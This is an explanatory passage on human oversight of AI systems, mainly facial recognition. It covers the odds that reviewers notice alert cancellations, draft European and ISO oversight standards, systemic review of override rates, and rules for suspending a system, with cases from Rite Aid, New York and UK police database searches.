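An operator should measure a veto's reach by counting how often every recipient notices a cancellation. In Baltimore County, 15 people received the gun alert. If each had a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation, independently of the others, all 15 would notice it only 46% of the time. Sending the alert to three people instead of 15 would raise this to 86%. Raising each person's chance to 99%, with all 15 still receiving the alert, would have about the same effect.

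### What the standards and audits cover

By late 2026, the main standards on human oversight were still drafts or offered only guidance. The European draft, prEN 18229-3, is meant to support the AI Act. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. This version has clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, overriding and reversing outputs, and bringing a system to a safe state.

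The draft also has clauses specific to remote biometric identification. One is headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which suggests that the software would have to block a match until people had reviewed it. Such a block could have prevented the missing reviews in New York. Another covers the independence of manual reviewers. On independence, the AI Act requires only that reviewers verify a match "separately".

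These requirements would fall mainly on organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's British listing of the same draft, the *AI trustworthiness framework*. A companion draft from the European standards committee CEN, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. Without logs, nobody can calculate what share of alerts reviewers checked in time.

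ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is an international draft that gives organisations of all types guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems. It entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, on 24 November 2025. Germany's comment period ended on 16 February 2026. Because the document offers guidance, an operator could ignore it without breaking a rule.

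Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives the most direct advice on measuring detection. In a non-binding guide to the AI Act, it recommends building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems to test people's judgement and whether they trust the system too much. This is close to planting false alerts.

Audits can measure some of these things without a standard. New York's Department of Investigation measured coverage when it found the missing supervisor reviews, but that finding doesn't show how many mistakes supervisors caught in the searches they did review.

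### Supervising the whole system

Some problems are visible only across many alerts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system or how people use it. They also describe compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The same person can have several of these roles, but information has to pass between the roles. At the stadium, a reviewer cancels one man's alert, while a system supervisor can raise the threshold, remove his photograph from the watchlist or suspend the whole system.

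At Rite Aid, this information didn't reach anyone who acted on it. The company could have suspended any watchlist photograph whose first five recorded outcomes were all "Bad Match". If one alert in ten is normally false and the errors are independent, this rule would suspend a sound entry only once in 100,000 times. It would have suspended the photograph from the Bronx, which produced more than 1,000 alerts. But because staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, the suspension would have taken about 170 alerts or more, instead of the five needed with complete records.

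The override rate is more useful here than for judging reviewers. If the share of false alerts doubled from 10% to 20%, the two reviewers would override about 84 alerts a day instead of 42, and a supervisor who checked daily would probably notice at once. Under a veto, wrong actions would rise from 58 a day to 116. A supervisor who saw only monthly totals could miss this for 30 days, and the system would take 1,740 additional wrong actions in that time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says this kind of review "sees individual harm late". The review also requires a record of what people and the system did, because a list of alerts doesn't show whom the police stopped or whether they had the right person.

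An operator should decide in advance when to suspend a system and who can do so. For example, it could require approval before every action if reviewers miss more than a third of planted errors in a month, and let the duty manager stop the system without asking whoever bought it. Otherwise, the decision may fall to the person with the most to lose from a suspension.

System supervisors need the four conditions too, and Sterz and colleagues say their definition can apply to roles beyond the overseer's. British police leaders had the power to raise the threshold for searches of the Police National Database and knew why they should, but they raised it only briefly before giving way to complaints from forces. Forces that want more leads can press for a lower threshold, and innocent people who turn up as candidates can't object if they never learn about the search. An outside regulator with the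 power to set a minimum threshold would be under less pressure from the forces.
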